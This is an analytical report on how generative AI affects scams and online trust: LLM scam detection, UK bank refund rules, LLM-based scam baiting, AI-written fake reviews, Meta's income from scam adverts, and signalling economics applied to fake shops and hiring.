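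Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, built a system to help identify scams when banks ask customers about suspicious payments. A customer may reveal the story gradually, saying first that she paid an electricity bill and only later that the company demanded gift cards. The system updates its guess about the type of scam after each reply. In 1,115 real customer-service conversations, it identified the correct scam type, out of six broad categories, up to 84% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the system helped customers keep their money.

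### Warning the target

A correct warning helps only if the target acts on it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested warnings during simulated scam calls. People who received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information did no better than people who received none. Continuous predictions of what the caller would say next produced stronger and longer-lasting suspicion. All participants knew that some calls might be scams, so the experiment can't show how warnings would affect someone who fully trusts the caller.

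Consumers can also ask a chatbot whether something is a scam. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that ChatGPT receives about 15 million messages a month from people checking for scams. It cites a survey of 1,034 American adults in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. Among older adults, who have some of the largest fraud losses, only 16% had.

False alarms matter less when people ask an AI model about a message, because they tend to ask about messages they already find suspicious. If half of those messages are scams, LLaMA 3.3's error rates imply that a "scam" verdict would be right more than 99% of the time. But about 6.5% of its "not a scam" verdicts would be wrong, and a doubtful customer might pay because of one. OpenAI found examples of ChatGPT correctly identifying each of the scam operations in its report, but these examples don't show how often ChatGPT wrongly reassures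 people.

### What banks stop

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Little of this can confidently be credited to generative AI, because UK Finance's figures imply that banks were already stopping 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016. The share was 64% in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* describes how banks began with fixed rules, then added maps of the links between accounts and models that learn from past transactions. Generative AI can add information from free text, images and recordings, and suggest why a payment looks suspicious. The article doesn't estimate how much this reduces losses.

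The £1.68 billion also excludes scams in which the customer makes the payment herself. To stop these, a bank often has to persuade the customer that she is being scammed. British bank branches do this partly without AI, by training staff to recognise warning signs and call the police. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in a van. UK Finance credits the training scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls.

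### Posing as a victim to find the money

LLMs can also help banks find mule accounts, the accounts that receive stolen money. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that used ChatGPT to email known scammers while posing as a potential victim. Over five months it contacted 2,638 scam addresses, and 1,285 (48.7%) replied. In 466 conversations, or 17.7% of all attempts, the scammer revealed a mule account. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days.

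The paper reports a success rate of about 32% among scammers who replied, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. The 32% matches a different count in the paper, 509 successes in 1,599 conversations. The yield is substantial on either count, but several scammers may have named the same account, and a disclosure saves money only if a bank acts before the next victim pays. The operators passed the information to financial institutions, but the study doesn't measure whether losses fell.

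A person reviewed each of the system's messages before sending it. For 34 days, staff could also edit the replies, and they left 69% unchanged. Disclosures took an average of 3.8 days during that period instead of 8.9, but about the same share of attempts succeeded.

*Victim as a Service* describes a system for investigating longer scams. It uses 37 invented personas and waits for scammers to contact them on social media. In one conversation, the scammer moved to WhatsApp after five days, gradually brought up Bitcoin, and on day 12 pressed the persona to install a trading app. The researchers hope to identify the apps and payment accounts behind such scams. But if the money goes to a cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no bank that can freeze it.

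It is also uncertain how much baiting it would take to hurt scammers, because the simulation by Satyam and colleagues assumed an unrealistically high share of baiters. For a sense of scale, UK Finance's members recorded the disruption of 12,438 mules in 2025.

### Who pays for the loss

Banks have more reason to use these tools if they have to pay for the scams they miss. Before October 2024, many large British banks refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% for most other payment firms. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, so it gained little from looking for money mules among its own customers.

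The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) now requires payment firms to refund most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were too careless, unless a vulnerability made the customer less able to protect themselves. The rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and payments abroad.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of scams was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million people sent.

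This seems to contradict the record losses to investment, romance and purchase scams that UK Finance reported for 2025, mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas the Frontier Economics evaluation counts it when the victim pays. To compare years fairly, the evaluation includes only losses that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment scams, which may take 18 months to come to light. Its data, which end in September 2025, do show the number of scam payments rising again that spring and summer, mainly in lower-value types such as purchase scams.

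The rules applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that the rules helped is that fraud fell most where firms had the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, but interviews support the explanation that liability motivated them to reduce fraud. One firm said its new liability was the main reason it invested in machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and better warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

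The PSR's own summary attributes the whole £73 million to the policy. Frontier Economics concludes more cautiously that the rules drove the fall "at least partially". It also suggests that the true benefit may be larger, because AI would probably have increased fraud without the rules, but it doesn't measure that effect.

Some scammers may simply have changed how they collect money. Annual losses from international scam payments out of personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused the whole increase, that would cancel more than half of the £73 million saving. After allowing for this, for firms' extra costs and for scams not yet reported, Frontier Economics puts the net benefit between −£4 million and £8 million a year. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing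 before the rules.

There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. But in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, so the effect could still appear as more people learn of them.

Refunds also don't take the money back from the scammer. According to the PSR (2026), victims got back 88% of their eligible losses in the first 18 months, but Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Banks covered most of the rest. Online platforms and phone companies pay nothing under these rules, even though most scams begin on their services. UK Finance wants them to contribute, which would reduce costs for the banks it represents.

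### Should defenders look for AI or follow the money?

Recognising AI writing is a poor way to recognise a scam, because honest businesses use AI too. Suppose that one in ten messages is a scam, and that AI wrote half of the scams and 30% of the genuine messages. If a perfect detector finds that AI wrote a message, the chance that it is a scam is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 16%

That is only slightly above the original 10%. If the detector finds that a person wrote the message, the chance is still about 7%.

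Payment controls avoid this problem because a bank can delay a transfer or freeze a mule account without knowing who or what wrote the messages. They also work against cash-out, the part of a scam whose cost AI reduces least.

Payment controls are weakest against investment scams, the costliest type in Britain, because victims tend to ignore the warnings. Banks could delay more transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, but that would also delay payments from many genuine investors.

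## Has AI increased fake shops, adverts and reviews?

A bank can act only when a customer tries to pay, and by then an advert has often led her to a fake shop and fake reviews may have reassured her. Generative AI can make the product photographs, video and reviews for very little money. The best evidence that AI has increased deceptive marketing is about reviews, where the measured effect is small. Counts of fake shops and scam adverts rarely record whether the fraudster used AI.

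### How each deception earns money

A fake shop takes the customer's payment and sends nothing, or something worth far less. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) finds that most people who lost money on such orders in 2025 never received anything. Others received counterfeits or goods unlike those in the advert. These often came from China, and return postage was too expensive to be worthwhile. AI makes the shop front cheaper to build, but the fraudster still needs a domain, a payment account and customers.

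Fraudsters use adverts with cloned celebrities to attract customers, usually to a fake investment platform or a health product. They could already put a stolen photograph next to an invented quotation, but a deepfake makes the celebrity appear to recommend the investment personally, which may persuade more people to click. AI also makes it cheap to replace an advert that a platform has removed.

Showing the advert costs much more than making it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters's 2025 articles on Meta's internal documents. One document estimates that Meta showed its users 15 billion adverts a day with clear signs of fraud. Another puts its income from them at about $7 billion a year. Together they imply that scammers paid about $1.28 for every thousand times an advert appeared:

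$7 billion / (15 billion × 365) = $0.00128

At that average price, a million displays cost $1,280, so saving a few hundred dollars on a video makes a modest difference to the cost of a large campaign. A fake shop that keeps $40 from each order covers its advertising costs if about one in 31,000 displays leads to a sale.

Sellers buy reviews to raise a product's rating and therefore its sales. In 2022, the marketing professor Sherry He and two colleagues described how this worked on Amazon before LLMs. Sellers recruited shoppers in private Facebook groups and refunded them after they bought the product and gave it five stars. Sales and ratings rose for a while, but ratings fell once the seller stopped buying reviews.

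Suppose a seller lists a kettle at $30, pays $12 to make and ship it, and gives the platform a $5 fee. If he refunds a buyer's $30 in return for a review, the review costs him $17. An ordinary sale earns him $13, so the review pays for itself if it brings in two more customers. An LLM saves the reviewer a few minutes of typing but doesn't reduce the seller's $17 cost.

On a site that accepts reviews without proof of purchase, a fake reviewer doesn't have to buy the product. The main costs are writing the text and opening accounts that the site won't close, and AI cuts the cost of writing almost to zero. AI should therefore add more unverified fake reviews than verified ones.

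Fake reviews can also support other kinds of fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that the advertising analytics company DoubleVerify found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews promoting thousands of malicious apps, some of which infected users' devices.

### Counts of fake shops and scam adverts

Shopping scams were the most commonly reported type of scam that began on social media in 2025, according to FTC data. More than 40% of people who lost money to a social media scam said it started when they ordered something from an advert. Reported losses to all social media scams rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022 and $2.1 billion in 2025, so about half of the increase came before LLMs were widely available. More than half of the 2025 losses came from investment scams, which makes the total a poor measure of losses to fake shops. The 2025 total is also slightly too low, because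 the FTC collected no reports during that year's government shutdown.

The FTC's analysis doesn't mention AI, and a customer whose coat never arrives may not know whether its photograph was real. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints doesn't show how many involved deepfake adverts.

### What Meta earned from scam adverts

Meta's $16 billion projection, 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, includes adverts for illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. The $7 billion from adverts with clear signs of fraud, a little over 4% of revenue, is a better guide to scams.

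Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate adverts. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged other suspected fraudsters more to advertise. If the estimates were accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers given a 90% chance of fraud would be fraudsters, and all 1,000 could keep advertising. Banning all 1,000 would also remove 100 honest businesses. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped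 slightly.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited adverts to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

Some deceptive adverts didn't break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The others included offers of 80% off a designer brand and adverts for fake concert tickets. Better detection of AI images wouldn't have removed these adverts, because the rules allowed them.

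Meta's enforcement against Chinese advertisers had a large effect. Adverts for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Chinese advertisers had access to AI tools throughout, so changes in how strictly Meta policed adverts explain these swings better than changes in AI do. The swings don't show how many scam adverts there would have been without AI.

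### How many reviews does AI write?

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, used ZeroGPT, a commercial AI detector, to check reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. They tested 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera products. The share of Yelp reviews flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1.5% in 2022 to a peak of 3.5% in early 2023, then fell to about 2.3% that July. On Amazon, the share doubled from 3% to 6%.

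Very few people were using LLMs to write reviews before ChatGPT, so nearly all the earlier flags were probably false positives. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the true share is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If ZeroGPT catches every AI-written review, the 2023 figures imply that AI wrote about 3.1% of reviews on Amazon and 0.8% on Yelp. If it catches only half, they imply 6.4% and 1.6%.

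Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, later flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of Amazon bestsellers, about 3%, as AI-generated (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). Because the products and the detector were different, the lower percentage doesn't mean that AI reviews became rarer after 2023.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, independently tested Pangram's detector on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and AI versions of each from four LLMs. When they set each detector's threshold to balance false positives against false negatives, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written Amazon reviews, compared with 1.7% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. For Amazon reviews under 50 words, Pangram's rate was 1.9%. If that rate applied to Spero's reviews, his 3% would fall to about 1.2%. But Spero counted only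 reviews flagged "with high confidence", and at a stricter threshold Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, so the true share is probably closer to 3%.

| Reviews | Date | Share identified as AI-written | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, San Francisco restaurants | July 2023 | 2.3% | Detector flagged about 1.5% before ChatGPT |
| Amazon, camera products | 2023 | 6% | Detector flagged about 3% before ChatGPT |
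| Amazon, bestsellers | July 2025 | 3% | Up to 1.9% of short human reviews flagged |
| Home, legal and medical services | December 2024 | 3.2% | Includes reviews only partly written by AI |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 0.7% | Counts only reviews that Tripadvisor caught |

The figure for home, legal and medical services comes from The Transparency Company, which uses software to find fake reviews. The Star's *The Internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024) reports that the company examined 73 million reviews and judged nearly 14% likely to be fake. The company was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million reviews. Even if all of these were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million likely fakes.

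Fake reviews were common before LLMs, although estimates varied widely. Fortune (2019) reported that the review-checking service ReviewMeta put the share of fake reviews on Amazon at "under 10%", while Amazon generally said it was less than 1%. A British government study published in 2023 found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was likely to be fake.

### AI-written reviews are not always fake

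A genuine customer may ask an LLM to correct her English or turn a few notes into a paragraph. Yelp itself introduced AI writing guidance for reviewers in April 2023, as Wang, Liang and Wei (2025), in *AI in the Pen*, describe. Amazon and Trustpilot told reporters that they would allow AI-assisted reviews, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

Tripadvisor removes AI-written reviews even when they are honest, because it doesn't want reviews to all sound alike. Tripadvisor (2025) reports removing 214,000 AI-written reviews in 2024, but its executive Becky Foley told CNBC that most such reviews come from real travellers polishing their writing. The site rejected or removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews that year, up from 2 million in 2023, according to PhocusWire. Much of this fraud can be done without AI. For example, Tripadvisor linked 360,000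 removed reviews to businesses that reward their own staff for positive reviews.

Spero found that 93% of the AI-written Amazon reviews had a "Verified Purchase" badge, and concluded that the badge was no longer a reliable sign of trust. But an honest customer who uses ChatGPT also gets the badge, and even before LLMs, so did someone who bought a product and was secretly refunded. Of the AI-written reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. That could be because of paid promotion, or because satisfied customers are more willing to let AI write for them. But Knight and colleagues found similar star ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews.

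### What happened on Trustpilot when AI improved

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses a different method, which does not require identifying AI text. It draws on 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024, and looks at the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released new models. If fraudsters were using these models to write reviews, unverified reviews should have changed more than verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a real transaction.

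The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points more. The change was greatest three to five days after the event. The two groups had moved in parallel before the events, so coincidence is a less likely explanation.

This effect is small. It would mean about 1,900 extra one-star reviews among the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews in the weeks after the ten events. This figure is approximate because the researchers averaged over companies' daily results rather than individual reviews.

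Lerman and colleagues suggest that some businesses used AI to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, leaving more of the criticism visible. Honest customers could also have produced the change, because a better chatbot may make it easier to write a complaint, and some customers may not bother to verify their purchases.

The effect came from new models, not price cuts. This makes sense because the text of a typical 33-word review already cost only about a hundredth of a cent at OpenAI's March 2023 prices. A further price cut would save a fraudster almost nothing, but a better model might write reviews that Trustpilot's filters miss.

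The researchers found no clear change in the total number of reviews. They found signs of bursts in which a company received 20 to 99 reviews in a day, but the evidence was weaker. Their method detects only immediate reactions to new models and prices, so it can't show how many of Trustpilot's reviews are AI-written or fake.

Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, and its automated systems took down 53% more than in 2023, according to TechInformed. Better detection could explain much of that increase, so the removals don't show whether AI has increased fake reviews either. Lerman and colleagues note that the share of reviews removed as fake had stayed at about 6% a year.

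### Can readers tell the difference?

Shoppers are very poor at telling AI-written reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults reviews from a set of 50 for home and kitchen products, half of them real Amazon reviews and half written by ChatGPT. Participants judged 50.8% correctly, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and more easily fooled by fake negative ones, which would help a business that posts fake reviews of its competitors.

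General-purpose LLMs did no better than the human participants and tended to label reviews as real. This is consistent with the low error rates in Jabarian and Imas's test, which used detectors built specifically to recognise AI text. But when Jabarian and Imas used a tool that rewrites AI text to make it seem human, GPTZero missed about half or more of it in most categories, although Pangram still caught most of it. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach found that a detector was nearly perfect on the kind of reviews it had been trained on but did worse on other text.

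Even a perfect AI detector couldn't show whether a reviewer had used the product. Platforms can learn more from purchase records and from patterns such as many new accounts praising the same business.

### The law on fake reviews

In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, whether a person or an AI writes them. The FTC can seek fines for knowing violations. Spero's claim that AI-generated reviews are illegal is too broad, since the rule doesn't prohibit a customer from using AI to describe a real experience.

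The FTC has been less strict with companies that supply the writing tools. In September 2024, it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of generating detailed reviews with claims unrelated to the user's input. A settlement that December barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. The FTC cancelled the settlement a year later because it concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the settlement unduly burdened AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews can still face penalties.

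Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

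## Does cheap imitation erode trust in brands and reviews?

Fake shops and reviews can harm honest sellers even when they fool nobody. If a shopper knows anyone can make a polished website in an afternoon, she may stop ordering from shops she hasn't heard of, including genuine ones. Economists developed the theory behind this worry decades before generative AI, in papers about used cars, education and brand names.

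### When buyers can't tell good sellers from bad

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when only the sellers know how good their products are. In his example, every used car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should sell. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and the price is $10,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than $10,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value to buyers falls to about $5,600. The same thing happens at any price, so nobody trades.

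Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business that dishonesty drives out. Fraud statistics don't count the sales honest shops lose this way.

The car market in Akerlof's model collapses completely because quality varies so much and buyers have no information about individual cars. Real buyers have some help from guarantees, brand names, chain stores and licences, which Akerlof lists as institutions that counteract the problem.

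Sellers can also try to prove their quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a signal is informative, using education as an example. A good worker is worth 2 to an employer and a weaker one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the good worker 0.5 and the weaker one 1, because the weaker worker finds studying harder. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The good worker gets the education, because it costs 0.75 and raises pay by 1. The weaker worker doesn't, because the same raise would cost 1.5. Education therefore reveals who is good even if it teaches them nothing. If it cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice and employers couldn't tell them apart.

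A well-designed website could work in a similar way. If a designer charges $3,000, a genuine shop that fills 10,000 orders over several years spends 30 cents per order on design. A fake shop that takes 50 orders before it has to close spends $60 per order, so it loses money if it keeps $40 from each. If AI designs the site for $20, the fake shop's design cost falls to 40 cents per order, and both shops can afford to look professional.

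A signal can remain informative after it becomes cheaper. If education became ten times cheaper for both types of worker in Spence's model, employers could still tell them apart by requiring ten times as much of it. Shoppers could likewise look for 500 reviews instead of 50. But this works only while faking the signal costs more than earning it honestly, and there is a limit to how good a website can look, so shoppers can't keep raising that standard.

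Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why a company might keep its promises even if no court could make it. Customers pay a trusted company more than its costs, and it loses that extra income if it cheats them. For example, a brand that brings in an extra $100,000 a year is worth about $2 million at a 5% interest rate, so its owner would lose money by destroying it for a one-off gain of $500,000. Klein and Leffler compare the brand to collateral. They also argue that luxurious shops, elaborate commercials and celebrity endorsements can reassure customers even when they give no information about the product, because a company can recover what it spent on them only through future sales.

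AI weakens the argument about commercials and endorsements, because a commercial that looks expensive may have cost almost nothing and the celebrity in it may be a deepfake. The owner of a valuable brand still has as much to lose by cheating as before. But Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which company they are dealing with, that they tell one another about bad experiences, and that a cheat can't start again under a new name. A fraudster who copies a well-known brand's website risks that brand's reputation instead of his own, fake reviews distort what customers learn from one another, and fake shops can change their names.

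### How a polished website loses its value

Bayes's rule shows how much a shopper can learn from a shop's appearance. In this invented example, 2% of the online shops she comes across are fake, and 95% of genuine shops but only 30% of fake ones look polished. The chance that a polished shop is fake is

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.6%

The table shows what happens if AI makes every fake shop look as good as a real one, and then what happens if fakes also become more common.

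| Share of shops that are fake | Share of fakes that look polished | Chance that a polished shop is fake | Chance that a plain shop is fake | Discount needed on a $100 item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 22% | $0.64 |
| 2% | 95% | 2% | 2% | $2 |
| 6% | 95% | 6% | 6% | $6 |

Fake shops are equally common in the first two rows, but a polished shop is three times as likely to be fake in the second. A shopper who understands this should trust polished shops less. She could previously avoid 14 of every 20 fakes by ignoring plain-looking shops, but now she would avoid only one. Genuine shops with homemade websites benefit because their appearance no longer counts against them.

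The last column shows how much cheaper an unfamiliar polished shop must be than a trusted retailer to be worth the risk. If the shop is fake, the shopper loses her payment and has to buy the item from the retailer for $100.

A $6 discount may be more than some genuine shops can afford. If a fifth of all genuine shops close, the share of fakes rises from 6% to about 7.4%, and the surviving genuine shops have to offer a larger discount. This is a mild version of Akerlof's spiral. It would soon stop if most of the survivors had comfortable profit margins.

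### What happened to job applications

The clearest evidence that AI has devalued a signal comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Prices in their data ranged from $30 to $250. They used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job.

Before LLMs, most workers spent less than two minutes on an application, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. In April 2023, the site introduced an AI tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for those from before LLMs. In data from March 2024 onward, a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the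 worker would do well.

Galdin and Silbert expressed the value of each signal as a price cut. For example, before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as lowering her price by $25.67.

| Improvement of one standard deviation in | Worth before LLMs | Worth after LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tailoring of the proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Worker's reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

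The two signals used to be worth about the same, but reputation is now worth about three times as much as tailoring.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from their proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer had to spend time writing proposals. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight.

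Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar shift in web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site. After the AI tool appeared, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and a reply strengthened by 22%. Employers who had recently hired changed their behaviour most. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but followed the market for only five months after the launch.

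The loss of information was smaller in some other experiments. Bo Cowgill and colleagues at Columbia Business School found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled from less qualified candidates by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which LLMs improved weak applicants' cover letters most, but this didn't win them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

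Hiring a freelancer is like shopping online because the buyer has to judge a stranger by what they have written. But shoppers may adjust more slowly, since someone who tries a new shop twice a year gets less practice than an employer who hires often and soon sees how the work turns out. It is also unclear how much a polished website ever revealed. Fraudsters could already buy kits with hundreds of website templates, so AI may have taken less information away from websites than from job applications.

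### What shoppers say and what they do

A yearly American survey suggests that people are relying on reviews more, which is not what we would expect if AI were destroying trust in them. *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 41% of the 1,002 American adults surveyed by BrightLocal, a marketing company, said they always read reviews when looking for a local business, up from 29% a year earlier. BrightLocal sells services connected with reviews, and its survey records what people say they do, not what they buy.

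In BrightLocal's survey, 49% of people said they trusted reviews as much as personal recommendations, yet 97% read reviews. Wide readership despite limited trust predates ChatGPT. Near Media's *Consumer Review Trust Down but Usage Up* used BrightLocal's data for 2015 to 2022 and found that readership reached a record in 2021 despite lower trust. Fake reviews had been prominent in the news since 2018, so AI can't have started the decline in trust.

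Someone who half-trusts reviews may sensibly read more of them. Murphy reports that 66% of people did more research after reading a positive review, while 34% were ready to buy or book. The most common reason for believing a review, given by 56%, was that other reviews said similar things. Checking whether reviews agree is a good defence against one dishonest reviewer, but an LLM can easily write 50 that agree with one another. It can also produce the good spelling and grammar that 36% looked for.

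Shoppers' standards have risen too. The share who would use only businesses with at least 4.5 stars grew from 17% to 31% in a year. Shoppers might demand higher ratings if these had become easier to fake, as in the version of Spence's example where education is easy to get. But Murphy suggests that higher prices and poorer quality have made people more careful, which could explain the change without AI.

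These answers are a poor guide to purchases from unfamiliar sellers. A person may tell an interviewer that she distrusts online reviews and then order a lamp because it has 3,000 of them. In the same survey, 70% had regretted a purchase they made after reading reviews, but regret doesn't seem to stop people from relying on them.

### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

Experiments with adverts provide better evidence of behaviour, although they usually measure clicks. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field study in which banner adverts made entirely by AI attracted 19% more clicks than human-made ones. Telling people that AI had made the adverts cut clicks by 31%. If that cut applies to the AI adverts' higher click rate, labelled AI adverts would get about 18% fewer clicks than human-made ones (1.19 × 0.69 = 0.82).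 Knowing that AI had made the adverts apparently put people off ones they otherwise liked.

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which AI-disclosure labels reduced adverts' click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, possibly because people thought the adverts had taken little effort and inferred that the product was poor. The effect was stronger for handmade products. This fits the signalling argument, since an advert that takes no effort is weak evidence of the effort put into the product.

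Labels don't always have this effect. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes a test of four kinds of video advert label on 900 Americans. None of the labels changed which brand people chose or what they thought of it.

These experiments measure reactions to AI, not fear of fraud. An honest company might use AI to draw a background, while a fraudster might steal a genuine photograph. Labelling rules could make the problem worse, because honest advertisers would comply and fraudsters wouldn't. Shoppers who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would then trust fraudulent adverts. Adams argues in *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* that disclosure is useful when AI has changed something important, such as the identity of the person in the advert.

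### Where trust goes instead

When one signal stops working, buyers can switch to others, as Freelancer.com's employers did. In the shop example, suppose that 90% of genuine shops but only 10% of fake ones sell through a marketplace that checks their identity and holds the customer's money until delivery. Fakes are 6% of all shops, but the chance that a shop on this marketplace is fake is

(0.06 × 0.10) / (0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90) = 0.7%

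That is almost as low as the 0.6% for polished shops before AI, so one hard-to-fake signal can replace the information that AI destroyed.

Refunds help in a different way, by reducing how much a shopper loses if a shop turns out to be fake. If her card company refunds 80% of such losses, the discount she needs from an unfamiliar shop falls from $6 to about $1.26. She doesn't have to trust the shop if she trusts the card company. Returns policies offer less protection because a fake shop can promise free returns and then ignore her emails.

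Verified purchase labels also keep some of their value, because a fake reviewer still has to buy the product. In the earlier kettle example, 20 paid reviews at $17 each would cost the seller $340.

Known brands should gain as well. If the discount a shopper needs to risk an unfamiliar shop rises from 64 cents to $6, a trusted retailer can charge about $5 more before she leaves. In Klein and Leffler's terms, this makes the retailer's brand more valuable and gives it a stronger reason to behave well. Shoppers pay the higher price even if nobody defrauds them.

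Trust can also move to sources that are no harder to manipulate. In BrightLocal's survey, the share of people who used ChatGPT and similar tools to find local businesses rose from 6% to 45% in a year, and 42% trusted AI recommendations as much as traditional reviews. But AI recommendations may draw on the same doubtful reviews. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI-written review summaries, cites research showing that leading LLMs can steer shoppers towards sponsored products.

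### What this costs new and small sellers

An honest shop that lacks the new signal can be worse off than before. In the marketplace example, 10% of genuine shops sell only through their own websites, and so do 90% of fakes. The chance that a shop outside the marketplace is fake is

(0.06 × 0.90) / (0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.10) = 36%

Nearly two-thirds of these shops are genuine, but few people would risk those odds. The owner of a new shop can join the marketplace, but then has to pay its fees. Akerlof warned that institutions that solve the trust problem can also concentrate power.

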